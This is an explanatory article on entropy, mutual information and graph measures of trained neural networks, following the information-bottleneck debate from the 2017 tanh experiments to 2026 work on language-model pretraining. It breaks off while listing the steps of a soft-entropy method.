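# Graph and information measures of trained neural networks, and what they explain about behaviour

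## Entropy, mutual information and graphs of a network: the basics

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers by small adjustments until the program does well on many examples of a task, such as labelling photographs or continuing a text. Nothing indicates what each number does, and large models contain billions of them or more, so nobody can tell how the program works just by reading them. Some researchers have therefore computed summary quantities on the insides of trained networks. Many of these quantities come from information theory, which measures how far knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and graph theory, which studies patterns of connection among a set of points.

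### Neurons, layers and representations

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. With inputs 1 and 3, weights 2 and −0.5, and a constant of zero, the sum is 0.5 and so is the output. If the second weight were −1, the sum would be −1 and the output would be zero. A neuron's output for a given input is called its activation.

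Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the input (for example, the brightness of each pixel), each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the output, such as a probability for each possible label. A layer's representation of an input is the list of activations it produces for that input, so a layer of 100 neurons represents each photograph as 100 numbers. After training, the weights are fixed, but the activations vary with the input. Some of the measures below use only the weights and others only the activations, and the two kinds can lead to quite different conclusions about the same network.

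### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory goes back to Claude Shannon's work of 1948, *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Shannon considered a variable X with several possible values, each with a known probability p(x), and looked for a measure of how uncertain the outcome is. His answer is the entropy:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely options has 2 bits, which is also the number of yes-or-no questions needed to settle it. A coin that always lands heads has zero. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten comes out at 0.469 bits. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.)

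Shannon proved that, apart from the choice of unit, no other formula meets three requirements. The measure should change smoothly with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely options, and give the same total when a choice is split into stages. For example, three options with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 have an entropy of 1.459 bits. The same choice can be made in two stages. The first stage, between the 1/2 option and the other two together, has an entropy of 1 bit. The second, between those two at odds of 2 to 1, has an entropy of 0.918 bits but is needed only half the time. The total is 1 + 0.918/2 = 1.459 bits. Shannon put little weight on the proof and thought that the real justification of the definitions lay in what followed from them.

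Often a second variable Y gives some clue to X. For each value of Y, one can work out how much entropy is left in X, and the average of these amounts is the conditional entropy, H(X|Y). The mutual information is the drop in uncertainty:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The mutual information between two variables X and Y is symmetric, so knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y by exactly as much as knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is never negative, and it is zero only when X and Y are independent.

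As an example, let X be a fair bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y be a noisy copy that matches it 90% of the time, with errors equally likely in both directions. Before anyone looks at Y, the uncertainty about X is 1 bit. If Y turns out to be 1, then X is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, and the remaining entropy is

−(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.469 bits.

The same amount remains if Y is 0. The copy therefore carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the original.

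Subtracting the copy's error rate from one bit gives 0.9 bits, which overstates the information it carries because the recipient does not know where the errors are. Shannon makes this point with a channel that has 1% errors and transmits 0.919 bits per symbol, not 0.99. A coin flip matches the original half the time, so the subtraction would credit it with half a bit, although it carries no information about the original. A copy that is always wrong carries a full bit, since anyone who knows the rule can flip it back. High mutual information therefore does not guarantee that the rest of a system makes any use of a variable.

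Mutual information is an average over all cases, and sometimes the question is about one case. For a single pair of values the corresponding quantity is

log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

which compares how often the two values occur together with how often they would do so by chance. This is the pointwise mutual information. Church and Hanks, in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, credit the definition to the information theorist Robert Fano and use it to find words that keep company with one another. In the example of the noisy bit, a matching pair such as (1,1) has probability 0.45, against 0.25 by chance, so its pointwise value is log₂ 1.8, or +0.85 bits. A mismatch has probability 0.05 against the same 0.25, which gives −2.32 bits. Unlike the average, then, the value for one sample can be negative: the copy was misleading in that instance. Weighting the two values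 by 90% and 10% brings back 0.53.

Davis, Bhatt and colleagues (2019), in *On Network Science and Mutual Information for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, use average mutual information to describe how neurons relate across a whole dataset, and pointwise mutual information to explain a network's answer on one image. Pointwise mutual information depends on estimates of how common particular values are, and these estimates are poor when the values are rare. Church and Hanks ignored word pairs that occurred five times or fewer for that reason.

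Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, name two properties of mutual information as important for neural networks. One is that it does not change under invertible transformations. If the values of X are scrambled in a way that can be undone, the scrambled version carries exactly as much information about Y as X did. This is convenient because two layers that encode the same content in different ways get the same score, but the score does not show how hard the information is to extract. If every photograph in a collection is scrambled in the same reversible way, the pictures still carry all their information about whether they show a dog, though no person could see it and a simple program might never find it. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby acknowledge that when the label follows from the input by a fixed rule, mutual information alone cannot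 distinguish a simple rule from an essentially random one.

The other property is the data processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

so processing can lose information about X but cannot add any. Make a noisy copy of the noisy copy, again right 90% of the time. The second copy matches the original when both steps are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and its information about the original falls from 0.53 bits to 0.32. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby apply this to a network by treating each whole layer as one variable. The layers then form a chain from input to output, and information about the input, and about the correct label, can only stay level or fall along it.

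The inequality applies to whole layers, so a single neuron deep in a network may well carry more information about the label than any single neuron before it. Suppose the input is two independent fair bits and the task is to report whether they differ. If the first layer has one neuron for each bit, neither neuron alone carries any information about the answer, but a second-layer neuron that compares them carries a full bit. This doesn't violate the inequality, because the first layer as a whole already held that bit. Information that is available only from several sources together is called synergy.

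All of this assumes that the probabilities are known, but researchers have to estimate them from activations. In a network without noise, the exact mutual information between a layer and its input is usually infinite or constant, so researchers use a rounded or noisy version of the activations instead.

### Measures on graphs

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, some of which are joined by lines, called edges. An edge may have a direction and a weight that expresses how strong the connection is, or only one of these, or neither. One small graph is enough to show the standard measures. In this graph, nodes A, B and C form a triangle, D, E and F form another, and a single edge joins C and D. It has six nodes and seven edges.

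The simplest property of a node to measure is how connected it is. When edges have weights, the usual measure is node strength, the sum of the weights on the node's edges. Barrat, Barthélémy and colleagues, in *The architecture of complex weighted networks*, use the example of airports, where an edge's weight is the number of seats on flights between two airports and an airport's strength is the total traffic it handles. If every edge in the two triangles has weight 1, C and D have strength 3 and the other nodes have strength 2.

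Strength barely separates C and D from the rest, and yet every route between the triangles runs through them. Betweenness captures this. Its formula is

B(v) = Σ σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ

where σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths from node s to node t, σₛₜ(v) is the number of those that pass through v, and the sum covers all pairs of other nodes. Ten pairs of nodes do not include C, and for six of them the shortest path goes through it, so C lies on 60% of the shortest paths it could lie on. D has the same share, and the other four nodes have none. Barrat and colleagues point out that a node with few connections can still be crucial in this way, as a bridge between regions.

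In *Efficient Behavior of Small-World Networks*, Latora and Marchiori propose global efficiency as a measure of the whole graph. It is the average, over all pairs of nodes, of one divided by the shortest distance between them. Neighbours contribute 1, nodes two steps apart contribute 1/2, and nodes with no path between them contribute 0. The two triangles score 0.69, while a graph with every possible edge would score 1. Deleting the edge between C and D lowers the triangles' score to 0.40.

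Betweenness and efficiency both depend on distance, which the researcher must define when edges have weights. A strong connection should presumably count as a short one, so a common choice, which *Dynamical Phenomena on Complex Networks* adopts, is to set the length of an edge to one divided by its weight. Many weights in a neural network are negative, and this formula would give them negative lengths, which make no sense here. Since a large negative weight is still a strong influence, researchers often use the weight's absolute value.

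A more basic reason for caution is that shortest-path measures suit systems in which something, such as a passenger, travels by the quickest route. Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, describe this as one extreme, in which signals go directly to a known destination, and contrast it with a version of betweenness in which signals wander at random. A neural network fits neither description, because each neuron adds up contributions from all its incoming edges at once. And if every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, all direct routes from input to output have the same number of steps, so without weights every neuron in a layer has the same betweenness. A neuron with high betweenness may still turn out to be important, but that needs a test, because it does not follow from the definition.

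The last two measures concern groups. A community is a set of nodes with dense connections among themselves and sparser ones to the rest. To score a division of a graph into communities, one could count the edges that fall inside them, but putting every node into a single community would then get a perfect score. As Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, argues, what counts is whether there are more edges inside the groups than chance would put there. Newman and Girvan's modularity measures the excess:

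Q = Σ (eᵢᵢ − aᵢ²)

For each community i, eᵢᵢ is the fraction of all edges that lie inside it, and aᵢ is the fraction of all edge-ends that belong to its nodes. If edge-ends were paired at random, a fraction aᵢ² of all edges would lie inside the community.

Split the example graph into its two triangles. Each contains 3 of the 7 edges and has 7 of the 14 edge-ends, so

Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) ≈ 0.36.

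Moving D into the group with A, B and C lowers the score to 0.12, and putting all the nodes in one group lowers it to zero. Newman and Girvan write that graphs with strong communities typically score between about 0.3 and 0.7.

A positive score is weaker evidence of structure than it seems. The formula subtracts the score expected by chance for one fixed division, but researchers usually search many divisions and report the best. Such a search will usually find a positive score even in a random graph. Newman and Girvan note that their algorithms always produce some division, even when the network has no meaningful structure.

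### Several graphs of one model

Researchers must decide what the nodes and edges of a neural network are before they can apply any of these measures, and there are at least four common ways to do so.

| Graph | What an edge stands for | When the graph changes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight graph | The learned weight between two neurons | Only when the weights change |
| Correlation graph | How strongly two neurons' activations vary together | With the set of inputs |
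| Mutual-information graph | How much one neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about another's | With the set of inputs and the method of estimation |
| Attribution graph | The estimated contribution of one internal feature to the next, for a single output | With every output |

(A feature here is a pattern of activity that researchers treat as one unit; it may involve many neurons.)

The same two neurons can be connected in one of these graphs and unconnected in another. Two neurons in one layer normally have no weight between them, so the weight graph has no edge there, but if both respond to fur, the correlation graph will have a strong one. Conversely, a neuron with a large outgoing weight has a strong edge in the weight graph but none in the correlation graph if it never becomes active on the inputs studied. Correlation and mutual information can also give different edges. If one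 neuron's activation is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and another's is its square, their correlation is zero, but their mutual information is 0.92 bits because the first determines the second completely.

Neuroscientists faced the same issue earlier, because an edge in a graph of the brain can represent either a physical pathway or a statistical dependence between two regions. *Connectivity Analysis in EEG Data*, a review of methods for electrical brain recordings, warns that the choice of nodes and edges largely determines how to interpret the graph. A claim that a network is modular is therefore incomplete without a definition of the graph's nodes and edges.

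### What a measure could explain

When researchers write that a measure explains a network's behaviour, they may mean one of three things. The most modest claim is that the measure describes how the network is organised. For example, its neurons fall into two communities, or a late layer carries less information about the input than an early one. A stronger claim is that the measure predicts behaviour, such as which of two networks will make more errors on new photographs, or whether a particular answer is likely to be wrong. The third claim is that the activity of certain neurons caused a particular decision. For example, the model labelled a photograph "dog" because of that activity, and would have labelled it differently without it.

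Success at one of these does not imply success at the others. For example, if a model's wrong answers tend to be long, length would predict errors without causing them. An accurate map of communities might not help forecast anything.

Two kinds of test help to distinguish these claims. One is a random control, which repeats the measurement on a network that lacks whatever training is supposed to have added. This can be an untrained network of the same design, with its initial random weights, or the trained network with its weights shuffled, which keeps the same set of numbers but destroys their arrangement. In brain imaging, *Higher Physical Activity Is Associated with Increased Attentional Network Connectivity* scales each graph measure against its average over 1,000 random graphs with the same nodes, the same number of edges and the same number of connections at each node. The conclusions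 a comparison can support depend on what the control keeps fixed. A random graph that ignores layers is a weak control for a neural network, because the layers, which the designers imposed, could account for the whole difference.

In ablation, the researcher disables part of the model, for instance by setting a group of neurons' activations to zero, and runs the model again to see what changes.

The random control is the main test for a description of organisation, because it shows whether the pattern is due to training. Ablation can then show whether the pattern matters to the model's function. If disabling one community damages one ability and spares the others, the grouping reflects some division of labour. A claim of prediction must first hold on cases that were not used to find it. A useful control is to shuffle the measure's values among those cases and check that the predictions get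 worse. Ablation offers a further test, because a measure that supposedly ranks neurons by importance should predict how much damage removing each one does.

A causal claim about a particular decision needs an intervention on that decision, and the simplest is ablation, which removes neurons from the network. Ablation also needs a control that removes the same number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layer, because a large enough cut will change almost any output. Even with this control, ablation can miss neurons that contribute. If two neurons each suffice to produce the label "dog", removing either one changes nothing, although both were contributing. Ablation can also exaggerate a neuron's role, because a layer with a block of zeros may be unlike anything the later layers received during training, and that alone may change the output. Researchers sometimes replace a neuron's activation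 with its average, or with its activation on a different input, which reduces this second problem but does not remove it.

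## The information plane of a small classifier

In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that neural networks do well on new inputs because, late in training, their layers lose input information that is irrelevant to the label. The evidence came mainly from plots of mutual information for networks of about 40 neurons. Within two years other researchers had disputed almost every part of the explanation, and much of the dispute was about how to estimate mutual information.

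### The information bottleneck

A photograph of a dog carries much more information than the label "dog". It also shows the grass, the weather and the angle of the camera. A representation that only has to serve for labelling could drop all this, provided that it retains whatever bears on the label. In 1999 Tishby, Pereira and Bialek turned this idea into an optimisation problem, the information bottleneck. If X is the input, Y the label and T a representation of the input, the best representation is the one that minimises

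I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The first term is the representation's information about the input, which raises the score by 1 per bit. The second is its information about the label, which lowers the score by β per bit, and lower scores are better. Suppose the input is two independent fair bits and the label is the first of them. A representation that keeps both bits scores 2 − β, one that keeps only the first scores 1 − β, and one that keeps nothing scores 0. For any β above 1, keeping only the first bit is best. For β below 1, keeping nothing is best, because the first bit's information about the label lowers the score by less than its information about the input raises it.

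In most tasks the trade-off is gradual. For each amount of information about the input there is a largest possible amount about the label, and these maxima form a curve. Tishby and Zaslavsky suggested in 2015 that the layers of a well-trained network should lie close to this curve. They also suggested plotting the layers on the information plane, which has I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical one. At any moment in training, each layer is one point in the plane. A layer moves up as it gains information about the label and left as it loses information about the input, which is called compression.

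### The 2017 experiment

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby chose a task small enough for them to run every possible input. Each input has 12 bits, one for each of 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely patterns. The label is 0 or 1, each about half the time, and depends only on properties of the pattern that stay the same when the sphere rotates. The patterns fall into 64 groups, and any pattern can be rotated into any other in its group. A representation that identified only the group would need at most 6 bits, so a network could compress the 12-bit input by at least half without losing any information about the label.

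The network had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. In all but the last layer, each neuron passed its sum through the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, an S-shaped function whose output lies between −1 and 1. The curve is steep near zero and flattens at both ends, so large positive sums give activations close to 1 and large negative sums close to −1. A neuron whose activation is close to either limit is called saturated. Training used stochastic gradient descent, which measures the error on a small random batch of examples, adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces it fastest (the negative gradient), and moves on to the next batch. One pass through the training examples is an epoch.

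The researchers estimated information by binning: they divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal intervals and replaced each activation with the interval it fell into. They then ran all 4,096 patterns through the network and counted how often each combination of intervals occurred in a layer. A given pattern always produces the same combination, so the estimate of I(X;T) is the entropy of the combinations. It is 12 bits if every pattern has its own combination and zero if all patterns share one. They repeated this for 50 networks with different random initial weights and random selections of training examples.

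The 50 networks took similar paths through the plane. In the fitting phase, which lasted a few hundred epochs, the layers gained information about the label. In the compression phase, which lasted thousands of epochs, their estimated information about the input fell. Nothing in the training procedure explicitly favoured simpler representations, and the researchers called their explanation of the compression phase their main result.

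Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the fall in mutual information between the input and a layer's activations to noise in training. The gradient differs from batch to batch. At first its average is much larger than these differences, so the weights move steadily towards lower error. After about 350 epochs the error is small, the differences are larger than the average, and the weights move mostly at random. They argued that this random movement leads to the most disordered arrangement of weights compatible with a low training error, and that such an arrangement would also maximise the uncertainty about the input that remains when one knows the layer's activations. Because the entropy of the input is fixed, greater uncertainty means lower mutual information.

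They also believed that compression largely explained why the network did not overfit, meaning that it did not learn accidental features of its training examples and do worse on new ones. But when they trained a slightly different network on only 5% of the patterns, compression removed information about the label as well.

They used the same theory to explain why depth helps. A network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) had not learned the task well after 10,000 epochs, while one with six had all the relevant information in its output layer within 400. If the number of epochs random wandering needs grows exponentially with the amount of compression, several small compressions are much faster than one large one. In suitable units, a compression of 6 would take e⁶ ≈ 403 epochs in one step but 3 × e² ≈ 22 in three steps of 2.

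They also concluded that attempts to interpret single neurons or weights might be meaningless, because random wandering can end in a huge number of different networks that perform equally well. If so, any measure that ranks neurons by importance would describe only the arbitrary outcome of one training run.

The paper reported the same two phases with a second artificial rule, but on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, it checked only the change in the gradients. It said that compression could explain the success of deep learning if its findings held for networks and tasks in general.

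### Other activation functions, no noise, irrelevant inputs

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, tested whether they do. They first reproduced the original plot with Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's code. Then they replaced tanh with ReLU, a common function that sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU activations have no upper limit, so the researchers divided the range from the smallest to the largest activation in training into 100 intervals. In every ReLU layer the estimated information about the input rose throughout training, and the network still generalised well.

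Binning was not the only possible cause, so they tried two other estimators. A kernel estimator treats each activation vector as the centre of a small cloud of random noise, whose width the researcher chooses. The estimate is high when the clouds of different inputs are separate and low when they overlap. The other estimator uses the distance between each activation vector and its nearest neighbours. On the 2017 task, both gave the same contrast, with compression in tanh networks and none in ReLU networks. An activation function that saturates at both ends, but more gently than tanh, produced modest compression, and a smoothed ReLU produced none.

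A model with a single tanh neuron between input and output shows why. When the neuron's incoming weight is small, all activations lie near zero and occupy few bins, so the estimate is low. As the weight grows, the activations spread over more bins and the estimate rises. When the weight is very large, nearly every input saturates the neuron, so almost all activations lie in the two end bins and the estimate falls back to about 1 bit. Weights usually start small and grow during training, so this alone makes the estimate rise and then fall. With ReLU, half the inputs give an activation of zero and the other activations keep spreading as the weight grows, so the estimate keeps rising.

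Saxe and colleagues tested the role of noise by training with the whole training set at every step, which removes all randomness from the updates. The tanh networks still compressed about as much as before. In ReLU networks, the gradients also changed from steady to noisy, but the networks did not compress. The theoretical argument also has a gap. Random wandering affects how weights vary from one training run to another, but the mutual information in the plots concerns how inputs vary for one fixed set of weights, so disorder in the weights does not imply uncertainty about the inputs.

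They then looked for networks that compress without generalising or generalise without compressing, and found all four combinations. The tanh network in the original setting compressed and generalised, but it compressed and overfitted when trained on 30% of the data. Two networks without any saturating function did not compress, and one generalised well while the other overfitted badly. Although these networks are small, the results are enough to refute the claim that generalisation requires compression. They do not rule out that compression helps in some settings.

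One of their experiments does support the intuition behind the bottleneck. They built a task with 100 inputs, of which only 30 affected the answer. The layer's information about the other 70 rose and then fell, while its information about the whole input kept rising. The network discarded irrelevant information while it was learning the relevant part, so a plot of total information about the input could not have shown the loss.

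### Why the true value does not move

If the plots showed the true mutual information of these tanh networks, the points would not move during training. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) shows that the mutual information between the input and a hidden layer is infinite if the input is continuous and constant if it is discrete.

For a finite dataset, take the 4,096 patterns again. Before anyone looks at a layer, the uncertainty about the input is log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits. The tanh function never gives the same output for two different sums, so two patterns can share their activations only if their sums agree exactly in every neuron. For weights with many decimal places that practically never happens. Each pattern therefore has activations of its own, and anyone who knew them to full precision could look up the pattern. No uncertainty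 remains, so the mutual information is 12 bits in every layer and at every epoch. The same lookup yields everything the input reveals about the label, so the vertical position does not change either. (ReLU can produce ties at zero, but in wide layers they are rare.)

Suppose a continuous input X can be any number between 0 and 1, and the activation is half of X. Knowing which half of its range the activation lies in gives 1 bit about the input, knowing the quarter gives 2 bits, and knowing the eighth gives 3. Each further halving adds another bit, and an activation with unlimited decimal places can be located at every halving, so the mutual information is infinite even for a single neuron.

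A binned estimate of mutual information can change even when the true value doesn't, because binning discards the differences between activations in the same bin. Suppose a neuron's activations for eight equally likely inputs are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and so on up to 15/16. With four equal bins between 0 and 1, two activations fall into each bin, so each bin has probability 1/4 and the estimate is 2 bits. If all the activations are halved, four fall into each of the lower two bins, and the estimate drops to 1 bit. But the eight activations are still distinct, so the true mutual information is log₂ 8 = 3 bits both before and after.

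| Number of bins | Estimate before halving | Estimate after halving | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| 8 | 3 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| 16 | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |

If a neuron's output halves and its outgoing weights double, the next layer receives the same sums, so the network's behaviour doesn't change. Saxe and colleagues use such a rescaling to show that networks which compute the same function, and so generalise identically, can have different information estimates. They also changed the bins in the original tanh network, making them narrower where the function saturates, and compression disappeared from most layers. With bins as fine as the computer's number format, most layers stayed at 12 bits, and only the smallest ones dropped near the very end of training.

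Clustering by class can have the same effect as the halving. Suppose the four lower inputs have label 0 and the four upper ones have label 1, and training moves the first four activations close to 0 and the other four close to 1. With four bins, the estimates are 1 bit about the input and 1 bit about the label. They are the same after the halving, because the halving leaves exactly the inputs with label 0 in the lower bin. The information plane therefore shows the same point whether the activations have clustered by class or merely shrunk.

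### A network with real noise

Goldfeld and colleagues wanted a network whose true mutual information could change, so they added a small random number to the output of every hidden neuron, both in training and in use. This noise was part of the network and carried over into later layers. With it, the fine decimal places of the outputs no longer reveal the input, the mutual information is finite, and it cannot increase from one layer to the next. To check that such networks still resemble ordinary ones, they trained classifiers on MNIST with different amounts of noise. A network without noise made 50 errors on average, one with a noise level of 0.1 made 51, and one with a level of 0.5 made 2,200. At low noise levels, the representations were also similar to those of the noiseless network.

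Their estimator computes mutual information as the entropy of a layer's activations, which measures how spread out they are, minus the entropy due to noise alone. For the first term, it runs the dataset through the network, records the layer's activations just before the layer's own noise is added, and centres a bell curve with the known width of that noise on each one. The average of these curves approximates the distribution of the layer's activations, and the estimator computes its entropy by random sampling. For the second term, it repeats the procedure with many runs of a single input and averages the resulting entropies over inputs.

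The researchers proved a limit on the estimator's error, which few earlier studies of this kind had. The limit shrinks with the square root of the number of samples but grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the layer. The theorem requires 4 billion samples to limit the error to about a tenth of the plot's scale in a layer of this tiny network. Because that was impractical, they used 4 million, after checking that more samples did not change the result.

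This method showed that compression did occur in the noisy version of the 2017 network. In the layer with three neurons, where each representation is a point in a cube, information about the input rose until epoch 28 as the points spread out along a curve. Around epoch 80 the points began to gather in clusters, mostly of inputs with the same label, and the information fell. Later, saturation pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the cube, and the information fell further. Clustering reduced the information because noise makes nearby points indistinguishable, so the layer's output no longer identifies which of the clustered inputs the network received.

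Saturation can cause clustering, but Goldfeld and colleagues found that clustering can have other causes. A version of the network with no curved activation function also formed clusters and compressed, which contradicts the view that compression needs a function that saturates at both ends. When they kept tanh but constrained the weights in a way that discouraged saturation, the clusters and the compression both disappeared. That network classified 98% of test cases correctly, against 97% for the one that compressed. In the compressing network, the test loss also began to rise around epoch 3,200, while two of its layers were still compressing.

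They then went back to ordinary networks without noise. The binned estimate again rose and fell with the degree of clustering, so they concluded that earlier researchers had been measuring clustering. However, the estimate can track clustering only within a limited range. In an MNIST network with much wider layers, even two bins per neuron gave nearly every one of 10,000 images its own combination of bins, so the estimate stayed at its maximum even though the distances between activation vectors for images of the same digit had shrunk.

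### Geiger's survey

By 2020 many groups had drawn information planes, and their results disagreed. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) tabulated 20 studies. Five found no compression and nine gave inconsistent results. Six rejected a causal link between compression and generalisation, including a later one that Schwartz-Ziv himself wrote with Alemi.

Geiger thinks much of the disagreement is only apparent, because different estimators measure different things under the same axis labels. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, for instance, adapted their bins to each layer and epoch. They saw compression in some ReLU networks but not on average, and it could come early, late or never, depending on the initial weights. Elad and colleagues found compression only when they penalised large weights, which shrinks the activations. The noise width in a kernel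 estimate plays the same role as bin size, so switching to a kernel estimate does not remove the problem.

Some published values cannot be correct measurements of information. In a kernel estimate by Fang and colleagues, the last layer of an MNIST classifier carried about 1 bit about the label, although the network was right about 97% of the time. With ten equally common digits, that accuracy requires about 3 bits. Binned estimates can also increase from one layer to the next, because the bins exist only in the analysis and the network passes on unrounded activations. Schiemer and Ye observed this in a network whose third hidden layer had 2 neurons and whose fourth had 12. A narrow layer has fewer possible combinations of bins, which may partly explain why the 2017 estimates fell so neatly from layer to layer, as the layers got narrower.

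Geiger concludes that compression in the plane is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation, but he proposes keeping the plot and reading it geometrically. For each layer and epoch, two numbers summarise how much the activations cluster or shrink and how well the classes separate. The plot can show how a change in the training method affects a layer, which a curve of test accuracy cannot. Overfitting often shows up too, as a rise and then a fall in the estimated information about the label on held-out data.

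This is a reasonable defence, but it reduces the plot to a description of how the layers are organised. Clustering and shrinking also remain hard to tell apart, as in the example with eight inputs. Distances between activations, within and between classes, are probably a better measure of clustering because they don't require a choice of bins.

### The dispute since 2025

Recent papers mostly treat the 2017 account as a proposal that did not hold up in general. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) calls the study a landmark and says the idea continues to inspire research, but also says the compression phase may be an artefact of the activation function, which undermines it as a causal explanation of generalisation. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), which applies the information plane to language models, also notes the objections, though it wrongly says the 2017 networks were trained on MNIST.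 The two gradient phases have held up better. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) describes them in networks that solve physical equations, followed by a third phase in which the gradients agree again and the error on new points falls faster.

In the cleanest new test, *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026), Nothnagel and Geiger avoided the degenerate case by training 375 networks in which the neurons they measured output only 0 or 1. A layer of ten such neurons has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, so its mutual information with the input is finite and can be estimated without choosing bins, but the estimate still requires enough samples. They calculate that the 10,000 test images of MNIST suffice for a layer of about ten binary neurons, and the 800 or so held-out patterns of the 2017 task for about seven.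 In wider layers, each sample tends to have its own state, and the estimate levels off at the logarithm of the number of samples, whatever the true value. They also calculate that an earlier study, which stored each activation in 8 bits, would have needed about 10³⁵ samples for a layer of eight neurons.

Most of the networks ended training with at least 25% less information about the input than they had at their peak. This drop is common enough to count as a real phenomenon, but the figure includes any network that finishes that far below its peak, so it does not establish a separate late phase. In the examples Nothnagel and Geiger plot, the peak came in the first epoch. Ordinary networks instead show an initial rise, which they suggest may come from small initial weights that leave most bins empty. If so, part of the original fitting phase also resulted from the binning.

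They found no consistent link between compression and accuracy. Across architectures and datasets, the rank correlation between a layer's final information about the input and the network's accuracy ranged from −0.76 to +0.86. A negative value means that more compressed networks did better. On the 2017 task, the correlation was about +0.5 in the two layers narrow enough for reliable estimates, so the more compressed networks tended to be less accurate. Nothnagel and Geiger offer a plausible reason. A representation can lose information because the network has discarded irrelevant detail or because it has failed to learn the task, and the amount lost does not show which happened. Their networks were small, but these are among the few results in which the horizontal axis actually shows a layer's information about the input.

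Another line of work starts from the clusters. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, add a little noise to the last hidden representation and prove that

I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y) ≤ V / (2σ²)

Here Z is the noisy representation, σ is the size of the noise, and V is the average squared distance between an input's representation and the average for its class, after rescaling so that shrinking alone has no effect. The left side is the information about the input that is useless for predicting the label. If the classes contract to tight clusters, both V and this information approach zero. This contraction, called neural collapse, is known to occur late in training, and Sakamoto and Sato show that it can happen long after the network fits its training examples. That delay would explain a separate compression phase without relying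 on noisy gradients.

They also prove that a small V, together with well-placed class averages, limits the error on new inputs. Tight clusters could therefore produce both compression and generalisation, without either having to cause the other. Tight clusters guarantee little surplus information, but a classifier can do well without them, as the constrained tanh network of Goldfeld and colleagues did. The bound is also weak unless V is very small, because it multiplies V by 5,000 when σ = 0.01.

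Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, keep the idea of compression but measure it with a different quantity. They tested five activation functions and found that the standard plot shows compression only for tanh. They then replaced the quantity on the horizontal axis with one based on synergy between inputs, which falls during training for all five. They still use binning, because slower estimators would be impractical at every epoch and they aim only to follow trends. In the earlier experiments, the trends changed with the bins, so the new measure needs the same check with other bins and estimators.

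A better general-purpose estimator would help, but none is in sight for wide layers. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, tested several types of estimator on data with known mutual information, from simple artificial distributions to images, and found that each type beats the others in some settings. They also note that the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the mutual information. Wide layers combine many variables with large mutual information. Simple methods such as binning and nearest neighbours break down easily under the first condition, and estimators that train a classifier to recognise matching pairs have trouble with the second. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, add that there has been no accepted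 test for when estimators based on neural networks fail, so a researcher may get a wrong value without warning.

*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) therefore measures how well a simple decoder can reconstruct a layer's input from its output. This is closer to usable information (what a decoder of a stated, limited kind can extract) than to mutual information.

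## Compression during the pretraining of language models

The 2017 information plane came from networks of about 40 neurons trained on a task with 4,096 possible inputs. A language model has thousands of neurons in every layer and can take almost any text as input. The longest stage of its training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. In April 2026, Henry Conklin and colleagues published information planes for this stage in *Learning is Forgetting*. They used OLMo2, a family of models whose developers had released copies saved during pretraining, and ran the same 10,000 samples from C4, a broad crawl of the web, through each copy.

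They conclude that pretraining approaches an optimal compression of the training data, and that models that compress better score higher on benchmarks. If they are right, the information plane would predict the behaviour of language models, although it did not reliably predict the behaviour of small classifiers.

### Soft entropy

OLMo2 models are transformers, which produce one representation per token in each layer. It depends on that token and on all the tokens before it. The 32-billion-parameter model has 64 layers with 5,120 activations per token, and sorting each activation into one of 50 bins would take 50 times the memory. Conklin and colleagues instead use soft entropy, a method that Conklin (2025) introduced in a doctoral thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings*. It has five steps:

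1. Divide each representation by its length, so that only its direction remains. All representations now lie on a sphere of radius 1.
2. Choose 100 directions at random and compute the cosine between each representation and each direction. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.
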